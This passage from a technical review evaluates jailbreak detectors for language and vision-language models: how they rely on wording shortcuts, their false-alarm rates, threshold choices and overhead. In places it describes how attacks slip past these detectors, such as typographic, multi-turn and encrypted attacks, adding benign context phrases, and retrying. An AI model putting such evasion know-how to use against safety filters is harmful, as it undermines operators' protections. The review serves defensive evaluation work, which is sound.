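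Next, they asked GPT-4o to rewrite harmful prompts with harmless content while keeping the grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Across three models, four harmful collections and two harmless training sets, the SVMs still flagged 63% to 92% of the rewritten prompts. GPT-4o then paraphrased the rewritten prompts so that they no longer followed the originals' wording. The table shows the share flagged by SVMs trained with Alpaca as the harmless set.

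| Language model | Source of the prompts | Harmless rewrite | Paraphrase of the rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | AdvBench | 75.6% | 17.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | HarmBench | 75.5% | 9.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AdvBench | 79.4% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HarmBench | 79.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AdvBench | 73.6% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | HarmBench | 63.5% | 0.0% |

Both versions are harmless, so the large difference between them must come from the wording. This is strong evidence that the SVMs rely heavily on style, with two reservations. First, GPT-4o had instructions to choose similar-sounding words, which can produce strange sentences, and paraphrasing probably removes the strangeness along with the original wording. Second, Wang and colleagues didn't report results for GPT-4o's paraphrases of the harmful originals. If the SVMs still flagged those, they would have learned something about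 harm as well as style.

Single words mislead the SVMs too. They flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe prompts, such as the question about killing a Python process.

The language models themselves did much better when Wang and colleagues asked them whether a prompt was safe. Three models classified 96.5% to 99.8% of the AdvBench and HarmBench prompts as harmful and at least 99.8% of the Alpaca and Dolly prompts as harmless. So the models can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, but the SVMs didn't learn to do so from the hidden states. The hidden states may contain the information in a form that can't be learned from two training collections. Or the model may compute it only when asked, which would leave less information for a detector that reads the state before an ordinary answer.

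Wang and colleagues' comparison of base models with their instruction-tuned versions also gives some reason to doubt that safety training supplies the signal. SVMs caught 33.1%, 46.7% and 45.7% of AdvBench prompts on the three base models, and 34.2%, 41.7% and 43.4% on the same models after tuning. Wang and colleagues describe the tuned models as slightly better on new data, but only one of the three was.

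### How far the text results apply to VLM detectors

Gan and colleagues found a similar problem in VLMs, where SVMs that were nearly perfect on their own two datasets often failed on others. Operators should therefore worry most about detectors trained on only one collection per label. These include LoD's layer classifiers, although LoD also uses an autoencoder as a separate step.

RCS learns from six collections, including harmless commands from Alpaca and harmful ones from AdvBench, so grammar is a less useful clue for telling the two classes apart. Its results on mostly new collections are far better than those of Wang and colleagues' SVMs. With LLaVA, KCD flags an average of 10.1% of about 900 harmless test prompts, or about 91 prompts. Even if all of these came from XSTest's 250 safe prompts, KCD would have flagged about 36% of that set, which is below the range for Wang and colleagues'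 SVMs.

More varied training data therefore seem to help a lot. But the two sets of experiments also differ in their models, layers and scoring rule, so the data may not explain all of the improvement.

### JailDAM on harmless data it hasn't seen

JailDAM is a one-class detector. In its original test, the harmless prompts came from much the same source as its training data. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* repeated that test, then added harmless prompts from other domains, including VQA-RAD, a set of questions about medical scans.

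| Test | AUROC | Precision | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original harmless data | 0.913 | 0.949 | 0.976 |
| With unseen harmless data | 0.706 | 0.569 | 0.945 |

JailDAM still catches nearly all the attacks, but it no longer separates them well from harmless prompts. Its AUROC of 0.706 means a random harmless prompt scores higher than a random attack about 29% of the time, up from 9%.

The fall in precision is harder to interpret because precision depends on the ratio of harmful to harmless prompts. The precision and TPR imply about 5 false alarms per 100 harmful prompts in the original test and 72 in the new one. A higher proportion of harmless prompts in the new test could explain some of that increase. AUROC doesn't depend on this ratio, so it is the better evidence that the detector mistakes unfamiliar subjects for harm.

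This is a serious problem for JailDAM. The re-test is weak evidence about VLMShield, which also uses CLIP embeddings, because VLMShield is trained on both harmful and harmless prompts.

### LoD with more varied harmless questions

LoD handles a change of harmless data much better. Liang and colleagues kept the attack prompts the same and replaced the 400 SEED-Bench questions with 400 from MM-Vet v2, so any change in AUROC must come from the harmless prompts. LoD scores each prompt by its reconstruction error, and the last two columns give the average error for harmless prompts.

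| Protected model | Average AUROC, SEED-Bench | Average AUROC, MM-Vet v2 | Lowest AUROC, MM-Vet v2 | Error, SEED-Bench | Error, MM-Vet v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 0.9999 | 0.980 | 0.964 | 0.010 | 0.107 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.9999 | 0.982 | 0.936 | 0.008 | 0.106 |
| CogVLM | 0.9999 | 0.968 | 0.891 | 0.002 | 0.080 |

These averages are still very good, but the near-perfect scores clearly depended on SEED-Bench's similarity to LoD's training questions. MM-Vet v2 questions have average errors at least ten times as high. On all three models, this average even exceeds the alarm threshold that Liang and colleagues chose. (A few very high errors pull the average up, so this doesn't mean that LoD flags most of the questions.)

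LoD scores lowest on the MML attack, which encrypts the request, when tested on Qwen2.5-VL and CogVLM. With MM-Vet v2 as the harmless set, the gradient-based detector GradSafe beats LoD on MML for all three models, scoring 0.996 to LoD's 0.971 on LLaVA, 0.986 to 0.936 on Qwen2.5-VL, and 1.000 to 0.891 on CogVLM. LoD still has the higher average because GradSafe does poorly on several other attacks.

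MM-Vet v2 is also a fairly easy test, because its questions are ordinary ones about images that few people would mistake for attacks. Harmless image questions with alarming words or pictures, modelled on XSTest, would better test whether LoD recognises intent.

### One detector, three papers and five scores

HiddenDetect fits no weights, so it has little chance to memorise a collection. It is therefore useful for seeing how much a score can change with the test. Three papers report its AUROC on the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.6:

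| Source | Harmful test prompts | Harmless test prompts | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | XSTest, FigStep as text and as images, MM-SafetyBench | XSTest, 300 written questions, MM-Vet | 0.922 |
| Liang and colleagues | MML, JOOD, HADES, VAJM and UMK attacks | SEED-Bench | 0.867 |
| Liang and colleagues | The same attacks | MM-Vet v2 | 0.807 |
| RCS paper, JailDAM's test | MM-SafetyBench, FigStep, JailbreakV-28K | MM-Vet v2 | 0.805 |
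| RCS paper, main test | XSTest, FigTxt, perturbed images, FigStep attacks | XSTest, FigTxt, VizWiz | 0.901 |

The figures from Jiang and colleagues and from Liang and colleagues are averages over separate tests, while those from the RCS paper are overall scores for a mixed set of prompts.

Only the two scores from Liang and colleagues isolate the effect of the harmless data. When MM-Vet v2 replaced SEED-Bench as the harmless set, HiddenDetect's average fell by 0.060 on LLaVA and 0.122 on CogVLM, but rose from 0.676 to 0.816 on Qwen2.5-VL. A harmless set can therefore be hard for one combination of detector and model and easy for another, which makes it risky to judge a detector on a single set.

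The RCS paper probably copied its HiddenDetect results for this test, including the 0.805, since they match those that Nian and colleagues published for JailDAM. Nian and colleagues name MM-Vet, not MM-Vet v2, as their harmless set.

Jiang and colleagues also used MM-Vet as the harmless set for their image tests, which makes the low score more puzzling. They report an AUROC of 0.846 for FigStep images, while Nian and colleagues report 0.577. Different harmless data can hardly explain this gap or the similar one on MM-SafetyBench.

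The main RCS test should be harder than JailDAM's because it includes XSTest, yet HiddenDetect scores higher on it. Some of the variation in the table therefore probably comes from how each group ran the detector, as well as from differences between the datasets. Comparisons within one paper are more reliable than comparisons between papers.

### Matched pairs and held-out attacks

Testing detectors on near-identical pairs of harmful and safe prompts, like those in SGXSTest, is the best available way to answer the sceptics, because a detector that only recognised which dataset a prompt came from would do no better than chance.

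But RCS uses these pairs to choose a layer, not to test the finished detector. One of its three measures, the SVM margin, is also weaker evidence than it seems. SGXSTest has 200 prompts, and a LLaVA hidden state has 4,096 numbers. With so many more dimensions than points, a linear boundary can almost always separate the two groups, even if we assign the labels at random. The margin can still help rank the layers, but its existence doesn't show that any layer represents harm. Repeating the measurement with shuffled labels would show how much separation to expect by chance.

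A better test would be to train RCS on its usual data and count the SGXSTest pairs in which the harmful prompt scores higher than its harmless partner, though this would still cover only text.

RCS also addresses this question by leaving one attack type, FigStep, out of its training data. With LLaVA, MCD misses 2.8% of the 900 harmful test prompts on average, or about 25. Even if all 25 were among the 150 FigStep attacks, MCD would still catch 83% of them, so it hasn't just memorised the wording of the attacks in its training data.

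The detector could still have learned a superficial feature that many attacks share. FigStep images show a typed list on a plain background, while the harmless images in the test are photographs that blind people took for VizWiz. A detector that flagged every picture of a typed list would pass this test. Adding harmless lists in the same format, such as the steps of a recipe, would show whether a detector does this. Jiang and colleagues ran a similar test for text with FigTxt, where HiddenDetect still scored 0.976.

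LoD is trained without any jailbreaks, which rules out memorised attacks as an explanation even more firmly than RCS's test does. But the difference between AdvBench and GQA could still lead LoD to flag anything that resembles a written request more than a question about a picture.

### Contrastive training

The RCS paper attributes JailDAM's false alarms to its one-class design and proposes a contrastive detector instead. In the main RCS test, the contrastive version of JailDAM has a much higher AUROC. At the thresholds the paper uses, the TPR rises from 70.6% to 93.4%, but the FPR falls only from 27.1% to 24.4%. The contrastive version therefore mostly improves by catching more attacks, and it still flags about a quarter of harmless prompts. The higher AUROC is still useful because an operator could trade some of the extra detections for fewer false alarms, but it doesn't show that the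 detector has stopped confusing unfamiliar prompts with harmful ones.

Contrastive training also can't remove a shortcut that is present throughout the training data. If every known attack is long and every known harmless prompt is short, a long harmless prompt will lie closer to the attacks than to the other harmless prompts.

### Clusters of similar attacks

Qi and colleagues reply that, in their plots for VLMShield, datasets with the same type of attack lie close together. This suggests that the grouping doesn't come from features peculiar to one dataset, but it could still come from a format that several datasets share. The harmless prompts in the plots also come from captioning datasets, so the plots don't show where a harmless typographic image would fall.

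VLMShield's results on new harmless data answer this question better. It learned what harmless prompts look like from captioned images, but it flags only 0.16% of MMBench questions and 3.67% of MM-Vet questions. These rates would be much higher if it flagged everything that didn't look like its captioning data, so it doesn't seem to have JailDAM's problem, at least with ordinary visual questions. The tests don't show how it handles harmless prompts that look like attacks, such as a long role-play game or a poster with instructions on it.

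### Multi-turn attacks

In a multi-turn attack, the user starts with requests that look innocent and makes them more openly harmful over several messages. The RCS paper tests MCD and KCD on SafeMTData, a collection of such conversations. Both fail to detect the attacks when none of these conversations are in the training data.

The paper then adds up to 50 SafeMTData examples to the training data, tests on 100 others, and repeats each test five times. Five to ten examples are enough for a large improvement, and precision on the original datasets holds up. This is encouraging for an operator, although someone still has to notice the new attack and collect those few examples.

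It is less clear what the detector learns from the five new examples. KCD scores a prompt by its distance to the 50th-nearest harmful example, so five more can barely affect that distance directly. The improvement probably comes from retraining the compression network, which learns to place SafeMTData prompts in their own region. The test prompts also come from SafeMTData, so the detector could pass by recognising the collection rather than harmful intent. The original datasets are mostly single requests and questions, so good precision on them doesn't show whether RCS now flags harmless conversations too. Testing this would take a harmless set of long conversations.

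The result also limits what we can conclude from held-out attacks. RCS transfers well to FigStep but not at all to multi-turn attacks, and we could not have predicted that failure from the FigStep result. Its performance on other new attacks is likely to be similarly hard to predict.

### Attackers who know the detector

Most attacks in public collections were not designed to evade a particular detector. An attacker who knows which detector is in use can look for prompts it misses, so good results on these collections may not hold against such an attacker.

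Qi and colleagues tested VLMShield against such attackers, with Qwen2.5-VL 7B as the protected model. They report an effective success rate, which multiplies the share of prompts that get past the detector by the share of answers that GPT-5-mini judged harmful. Their introduction gives a maximum of 1.41%, which appears to be the maximum for attacks that change only the text. Their results tables contain higher values, including 2.06% for one attack and 3.82% for another.

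Even 3.82% is low, but only partly because of the detector. In that test, 8.73% of the prompts got past VLMShield, and Qwen gave a harmful answer in 43.8% of cases. With a VLM that still understood and answered these prompts, the effective rate would be closer to 8.73%. In most of the other attacks too, the prompts that evaded detection more often were less likely to produce harmful answers. This trade-off helps the defender, but it might weaken with a stronger VLM that understands the altered prompts better.

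Attackers can also try more than once. If each attempt independently had a 3.82% chance of success, an attacker would need about 18 attempts for a 50% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, but a low success rate per prompt still gives little assurance if the operator never blocks repeat offenders.

The evidence for hidden-state detectors is more limited. Liang and colleagues didn't test LoD against attackers who deliberately manipulate the model's internal activations, and they list this as a limitation. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that some adversarial inputs may evade HiddenDetect, but they didn't measure how many. Du and colleagues and Gan and colleagues did run such tests, and their detectors became less effective but did not fail completely. Each group designed its own attack and reported a different measure, so we can't use these results to determine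 which kind of detector is most robust.

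## False positives, thresholds and cost in use

Most prompts that reach a deployed VLM are harmless, so a detector that blocks too many of them will irritate users long before it stops an attack. Detection also adds some delay to every answer. Published tests give operators only a rough idea of the error rates on real traffic at any threshold.

### Moving VLMShield's threshold

Qi and colleagues tested VLMShield at five thresholds, using MM-Vet for the harmless prompts and MM-SafetyBench for the harmful ones.

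| Threshold | False-positive rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.00% | 10.04% |
| 0.4 | 0.66% | 5.27% |
| 0.5 (default) | 3.67% | 0.00% |
| 0.6 | 9.54% | 0.00% |
| 0.7 | 16.16% | 0.00% |

In the table, VLMShield blocks more prompts as the threshold rises. This is unexpected because Qi and colleagues train the classifier to output the probability that a prompt is harmful. If VLMShield blocked prompts whose probability of harm exceeded the threshold, a higher threshold would block fewer. The results would make sense if VLMShield passes a prompt only when its probability of being harmless exceeds the threshold. An operator who assumed the threshold applied to the probability of harm might lower it to block more prompts, but this would let more through.

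The miss rate of 0.00% at the default threshold is also doubtful, because the main results give 0.71% for MM-SafetyBench. The threshold test may have used a smaller sample, or it may have used the text-based JailbreakV-28K attacks, which Qi and colleagues used in their other ablations and which VLMShield never missed. Either way, thresholds of 0.6 and 0.7 look like poor choices. Compared with the default, they block at most another 0.71% of harmful prompts and wrongly block at least another 5.9% of harmless ones.

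Whether 0.5 is a good choice depends on how common harmful prompts are and how bad each kind of error is. If $\pi$ is the share of prompts that are harmful, blocking a prompt $x$ is worthwhile when

$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{harmful})}{p(x \mid \text{harmless})} > \frac{1-\pi}{\pi} \cdot \frac{\text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{cost of a miss}}.$$

VLMShield was trained on roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. If its probabilities are accurate for such a mixture, an output of 0.5 means the ratio on the left is 1. If one in 1,000 real prompts is harmful, then $(1-\pi)/\pi = 999$, and blocking at 0.5 is worthwhile only if a miss is at least 999 times as bad as a false alarm. That weighting could be reasonable when a prompt asks for instructions on making a weapon, but it is hard to justify when a prompt asks for a rude joke.

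### Precision when harmful prompts are rare

Suppose an operator receives a million prompts, of which 1,000 are harmful, and the detector catches 99% of those. The number of false alarms then depends on the FPR:

| FPR | Where the rate comes from | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.67% | VLMShield on MM-Vet | About 36,700 | 2.6% |
| 1% | A possible target | About 10,000 | 9.0% |
| 0.16% | VLMShield on MMBench | About 1,600 | 38% |

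The two VLMShield rates come from the same detector at the same threshold. About one flagged prompt in 38 is harmful if the operator's traffic resembles MM-Vet, and more than one in three if it resembles MMBench. Real traffic probably doesn't closely resemble either benchmark.

In the MM-Vet case, catching the remaining 1% of harmful prompts would only raise precision from 2.63% to 2.66%. For half of the flagged prompts to be harmful, the FPR has to be about 0.1%, the same as the share of harmful prompts. RCS's average FPRs all exceed 10%, which would produce more than 100,000 false alarms.

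At an FPR of 3.67%, someone who sends 20 harmless prompts a day would be wrongly blocked at least once on about half of all days, compared with about 3% of days at an FPR of 0.16%, assuming that errors are independent. Moderators who spent one minute on each flagged prompt would need about 630 hours in the MM-Vet case and 43 hours in the MMBench case.

Lowering VLMShield's threshold from 0.5 to 0.4 would reduce the false alarms from 36,700 to about 6,600. According to the threshold table, it would also let through about 53 of the 1,000 harmful prompts. That is about 570 fewer false alarms for each additional miss. Many operators would probably accept the extra misses, especially as the protected model may refuse some of those prompts.

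At a threshold of 0.3, none of the 218 MM-Vet questions raised a false alarm, but the set is too small to show that the true FPR is zero. It could be as high as 1.4% (at 95% confidence), or nearly 14,000 false alarms per million harmless prompts. The 0.66% reported at a threshold of 0.4 doesn't match a whole number of questions, since one question is 0.46% of the set and two are 0.92%. Qi and colleagues may have averaged several runs.

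### Harmless diagrams that VLMShield blocks

Qi and colleagues examined all of VLMShield's false positives on MM-Vet and published two. In the first, the question is what comes after using a probe to spread a tyre puncture, and the image shows an eight-step repair. In the second, the question is "What is the second step suggested?" and the image shows a workflow diagram.

The paper explains the tyre example by its language about tools and altering materials, which also appears in harmful instructions. It calls the workflow question ambiguous because the steps could be those of a business process or a crime. But the diagram is part of the prompt, and a person who looked at it would know which was meant. VLMShield apparently doesn't use enough of the picture's content to distinguish the two.

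Both examples also resemble the FigStep attacks in VLMShield's training data, so the classifier may have learned to treat a picture of listed steps as a sign of an attack. Two examples can't establish that, but they are the kind of error to expect if the sceptics' explanation is right. In that case, VLMShield would do worse on traffic with many manuals, recipes or flowcharts than it does on MM-Vet.

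Adding a short explanation, such as "For this automotive maintenance task", corrected 94.5% of the errors. There were only eight MM-Vet errors (3.67% of 218 questions), so testing each one once could not give that percentage. Qi and colleagues may have tried several explanations for each question.

They regard this result as reassuring, but it could also be a weakness. If a few words about car maintenance can turn a blocked prompt into an accepted one, an attacker might get a harmful prompt accepted by adding the same words. A follow-up experiment could test this by adding harmless explanations to attacks that VLMShield catches and measuring how many then get through.

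### LoD at a false-positive rate of 1%

Liang and colleagues report the TPR of LoD and several other detectors at an FPR of 1%, with SEED-Bench questions as the harmless prompts. These are the averages over their five attacks:

| Detector | LLaVA-1.6 | Qwen2.5-VL | CogVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoD | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| GradSafe | 56.8% | 84.6% | 41.1% |
| HiddenDetect | 49.1% | 8.7% | 49.9% |
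| JailGuard | 11.0% | 1.5% | 20.9% |
| CIDER | 2.4% | 4.2% | 1.3% |
| MirrorCheck | 1.8% | 0.8% | 0.4% |

LoD does very well at this FPR, but the other results show that a detector with a high AUROC can still miss many attacks. HiddenDetect's average AUROC on LLaVA is 0.867, but at the same FPR it catches only about half of the attacks and none of the MML attacks. CIDER catches at most 4.3% of the VAJM attacks, even though it was designed to detect perturbed images, which these attacks use.

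The test has only 400 harmless questions, so an FPR of 1% means four false alarms. With so few, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 2.5%. SEED-Bench is also the easier of LoD's two harmless test sets.

An operator can't set the threshold on the test data, so Liang and colleagues also tried a more realistic method. They ran LoD on about 200 harmless questions from MOAT, another VLM benchmark, and set the threshold at the 90th percentile of the scores, which by design flags about 10% of those questions. The FPR on SEED-Bench was much lower. All the attack prompts scored above the thresholds, so the published F1 scores imply about 10 false alarms out of 400 for LLaVA, 12 for Qwen2.5-VL and 4 for CogVLM, or 1% to 3%.

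The same thresholds work less well on MM-Vet v2. Liang and colleagues don't report an FPR for this set, but we can work out a minimum from their other results. On LLaVA, the threshold is 0.075, the average score of the MM-Vet v2 questions is 0.107 and the highest is 0.747. The average would require the fewest flagged questions if every flagged question had the highest score and every other question lay exactly at the threshold. Even then, the flagged share would be

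$$\frac{0.107 - 0.075}{0.747 - 0.075} \approx 5\%.$$

The same calculation gives at least 7% for Qwen2.5-VL and 8% for CogVLM. The real rates are probably much higher, because few questions are likely to score near the maximum. The same threshold can therefore give an FPR of 1% on one set of ordinary image questions and more than 8% on another.

A stricter threshold would reduce these false alarms but could miss an entire type of attack. With CogVLM, all the MML prompts score between 0.19 and 0.26, and LoD's AUROC of 0.891 means about 11% of MM-Vet v2 questions score higher than a typical MML prompt. To flag only 1% of those questions, the threshold would probably have to be higher than nearly all the MML scores, so LoD would catch almost none of the MML prompts despite its fairly high AUROC.

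### Some benchmarks contain no harmless prompts

*MPIDetector* (Li and Li, 2026) points out that prompt-injection benchmarks typically contain attacks but no harmless queries, so they can't be used to measure a detector's false positive rate. A detector that blocked everything would get a perfect score on such a benchmark.

Li and Li's detector asks a VLM to reason about the input instead of reading the VLM's internal features. They test it on WAInjectBench, a benchmark that includes harmless emails, comments, image captions and web text. For the image tests, they add 72 harmless images from a public prompt-injection collection and 1,000 from Yoga-82, a set of yoga pose pictures. They report 100% precision on images, so none of the harmless images in that test caused a false alarm.

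The yoga pictures make the test larger without making it much harder. Li and Li chose them because ordinary safety filters often misclassify complex body postures, but an injection detector is meant to detect hidden instructions, which a yoga pose is unlikely to resemble. Harmless screenshots with pop-ups, warnings and instructions would be a more informative test.

### Activation probes on real traffic

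Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, has published a rate from real traffic. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a system that screens conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It starts with a linear probe on the protected model's activations, which scores the conversation continuously while the model writes its answer. If the score exceeds a threshold, a larger classifier, which Anthropic fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, examines the conversation too. The final score combines both:

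$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

Cunningham and colleagues ran the system as a shadow deployment on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. In a shadow deployment, a system normally scores real traffic without acting on the results. The probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic to the larger classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05% of queries.

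Anthropic's summary of the work, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, describes the 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries. The paper defines it as the share of all queries that were flagged, including any harmful ones flagged correctly. As long as harmful queries are rare, the false positive rate can't be much above 0.05%. In a million queries, that is at most about 500 false alarms. The paper doesn't report how many flagged queries were harmful, so we can't calculate the precision.

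The low rate is for the whole system. If the probe had blocked every conversation it escalated, it would have blocked 5.5% of traffic, more than VLMShield's FPR on MM-Vet. Cunningham and colleagues could use such a loose threshold because a false alarm from the probe only triggers another check. But the larger classifier never checks a conversation that the probe misses.

Suppose a probe escalates 5.5% of harmless prompts and 99% of harmful ones to a larger classifier, which then flags 1% of the harmless prompts it receives and 95% of the harmful ones. With the same million prompts as before, the system catches about 940 of the 1,000 harmful prompts and raises about 550 false alarms, for a precision of 63%. The probe alone would have a precision of 1.8%. The larger classifier runs on fewer than 6% of prompts, so it can be fairly slow without adding much to the average processing time. An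 operator could build a similar system for a VLM by using a capable model to classify only the prompts that VLMShield or LoD flags.

A probe alone can also have a low FPR with a stricter threshold. In a separate test on Claude Sonnet 4, Cunningham and colleagues set the probe's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. At that setting, about 1.4% of the jailbreak attempts in their test data succeeded. However, the probe flagged more harmless science questions than the larger classifier did, as one would expect from a detector that partly reacts to topic.

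There are good reasons not to expect the same rates from VLM detectors. Cunningham and colleagues don't mention images, so their results don't show how a detector would handle typographic attacks or harmless diagrams. Their system also covers a narrow subject that rarely comes up in ordinary conversations, whereas VLMShield and LoD have to detect many kinds of harm. Finally, the system Cunningham and colleagues describe reads the answer as well as the prompt, so it can wait for clearer evidence before flagging anything.

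The paper demonstrates a good way to measure false alarms. Because nearly all traffic is harmless, an operator can run a detector on it without blocking anything and use the share the detector flags as an approximate upper limit on the FPR. Measuring an FPR of about 0.1% from ten false alarms takes roughly 10,000 prompts, far more than the 200 that Liang and colleagues used to set LoD's threshold.

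### How much time a detector adds

Most of these detectors are fast, but their published times measure different things.

| Detector | Reported time | What the time covers | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLMShield | 0.34 s | CLIP and the classifier | Not named with the timings |
| LoD | 0.25–0.62 s | Probably the VLM's forward pass as well as the detector | One A800 |
| RCS, KCD version | 0.026 s | Only what the detector adds to a 0.638 s forward pass | RTX 4090 |
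| RCS, MCD version | 0.036 s | Only what the detector adds to a 0.638 s forward pass | RTX 4090 |

A hidden-state detector needs only the forward pass in which the VLM processes the prompt before it starts to write. The VLM runs this pass anyway for any prompt it answers, so if the operator's software saves the right hidden state during it, the detector adds only its own small calculation.

*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* reports that RCS adds about 4.0% to the forward pass with KCD and 5.5% with MCD when it shares that pass with the model. If the operator has to run the forward pass separately, RCS takes about 0.67 seconds. On these figures, RCS appears roughly ten times faster than VLMShield when the pass is shared and twice as slow when it is not.

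Qi and colleagues argue that detection methods that use a model's internals add substantial overhead. They report that VLMGuard takes 2.33 seconds with LLaVA-1.5 13B and 1.95 seconds with Qwen2.5-VL 7B, and they add these times to the full time the VLM takes to answer. But VLMGuard only passes one hidden state through a small network, which should take a tiny fraction of a second, so most of the reported time is probably a separate forward pass through the VLM. Counting that pass is fair if the operator can't use the same pass for detection and answering, but it greatly overstates the overhead for an operator who can.

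Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a linear probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model, would add about 377,000 operations per token. Running a separate model with only 4 billion parameters would add about 8 billion, or roughly 20,000 times as many.

An operator of a closed model can't reuse the model's forward pass for detection, so VLMShield is likely to use less computing power than reading the hidden states of a second, open VLM. The operator could also run VLMShield while the closed model processes the prompt and hold back the answer until both have finished. This would hide some or all of the delay but wouldn't save computing power.

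The overhead percentages in the papers also have different baselines. VLMShield's 0.34 seconds adds 4.2% to the time LLaVA takes to generate an answer and 8.8% to the time Qwen takes. The 4.0% and 5.5% reported for RCS are percentages of the forward pass alone, so its overhead would be a smaller share of the time for a complete answer.

Times from different papers can't be used to rank the detectors, because the hardware, models, prompts and settings differ. JailGuard, which has the VLM answer several altered versions of each prompt, takes 291 seconds in Qi and colleagues' tests with a 13-billion-parameter LLaVA, but 15 seconds in Liang and colleagues' tests with a 7-billion-parameter one. Model size can explain only a small part of this gap. The number of altered prompts and the length of the answers probably matter more.

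Even times reported in the same paper can be hard to interpret. CIDER doesn't use the protected model, yet Liang and colleagues report 0.75 seconds for it with Qwen2.5-VL and 1.38 seconds with CogVLM. On LLaVA, they report 0.25 seconds for LoD and 0.67 seconds for HiddenDetect, although both need one forward pass and little else. Differences in the code could easily account for this. The 0.09-second difference between LoD's fastest result and VLMShield's is much smaller than either gap, so it is no reason for an operator to prefer LoD.
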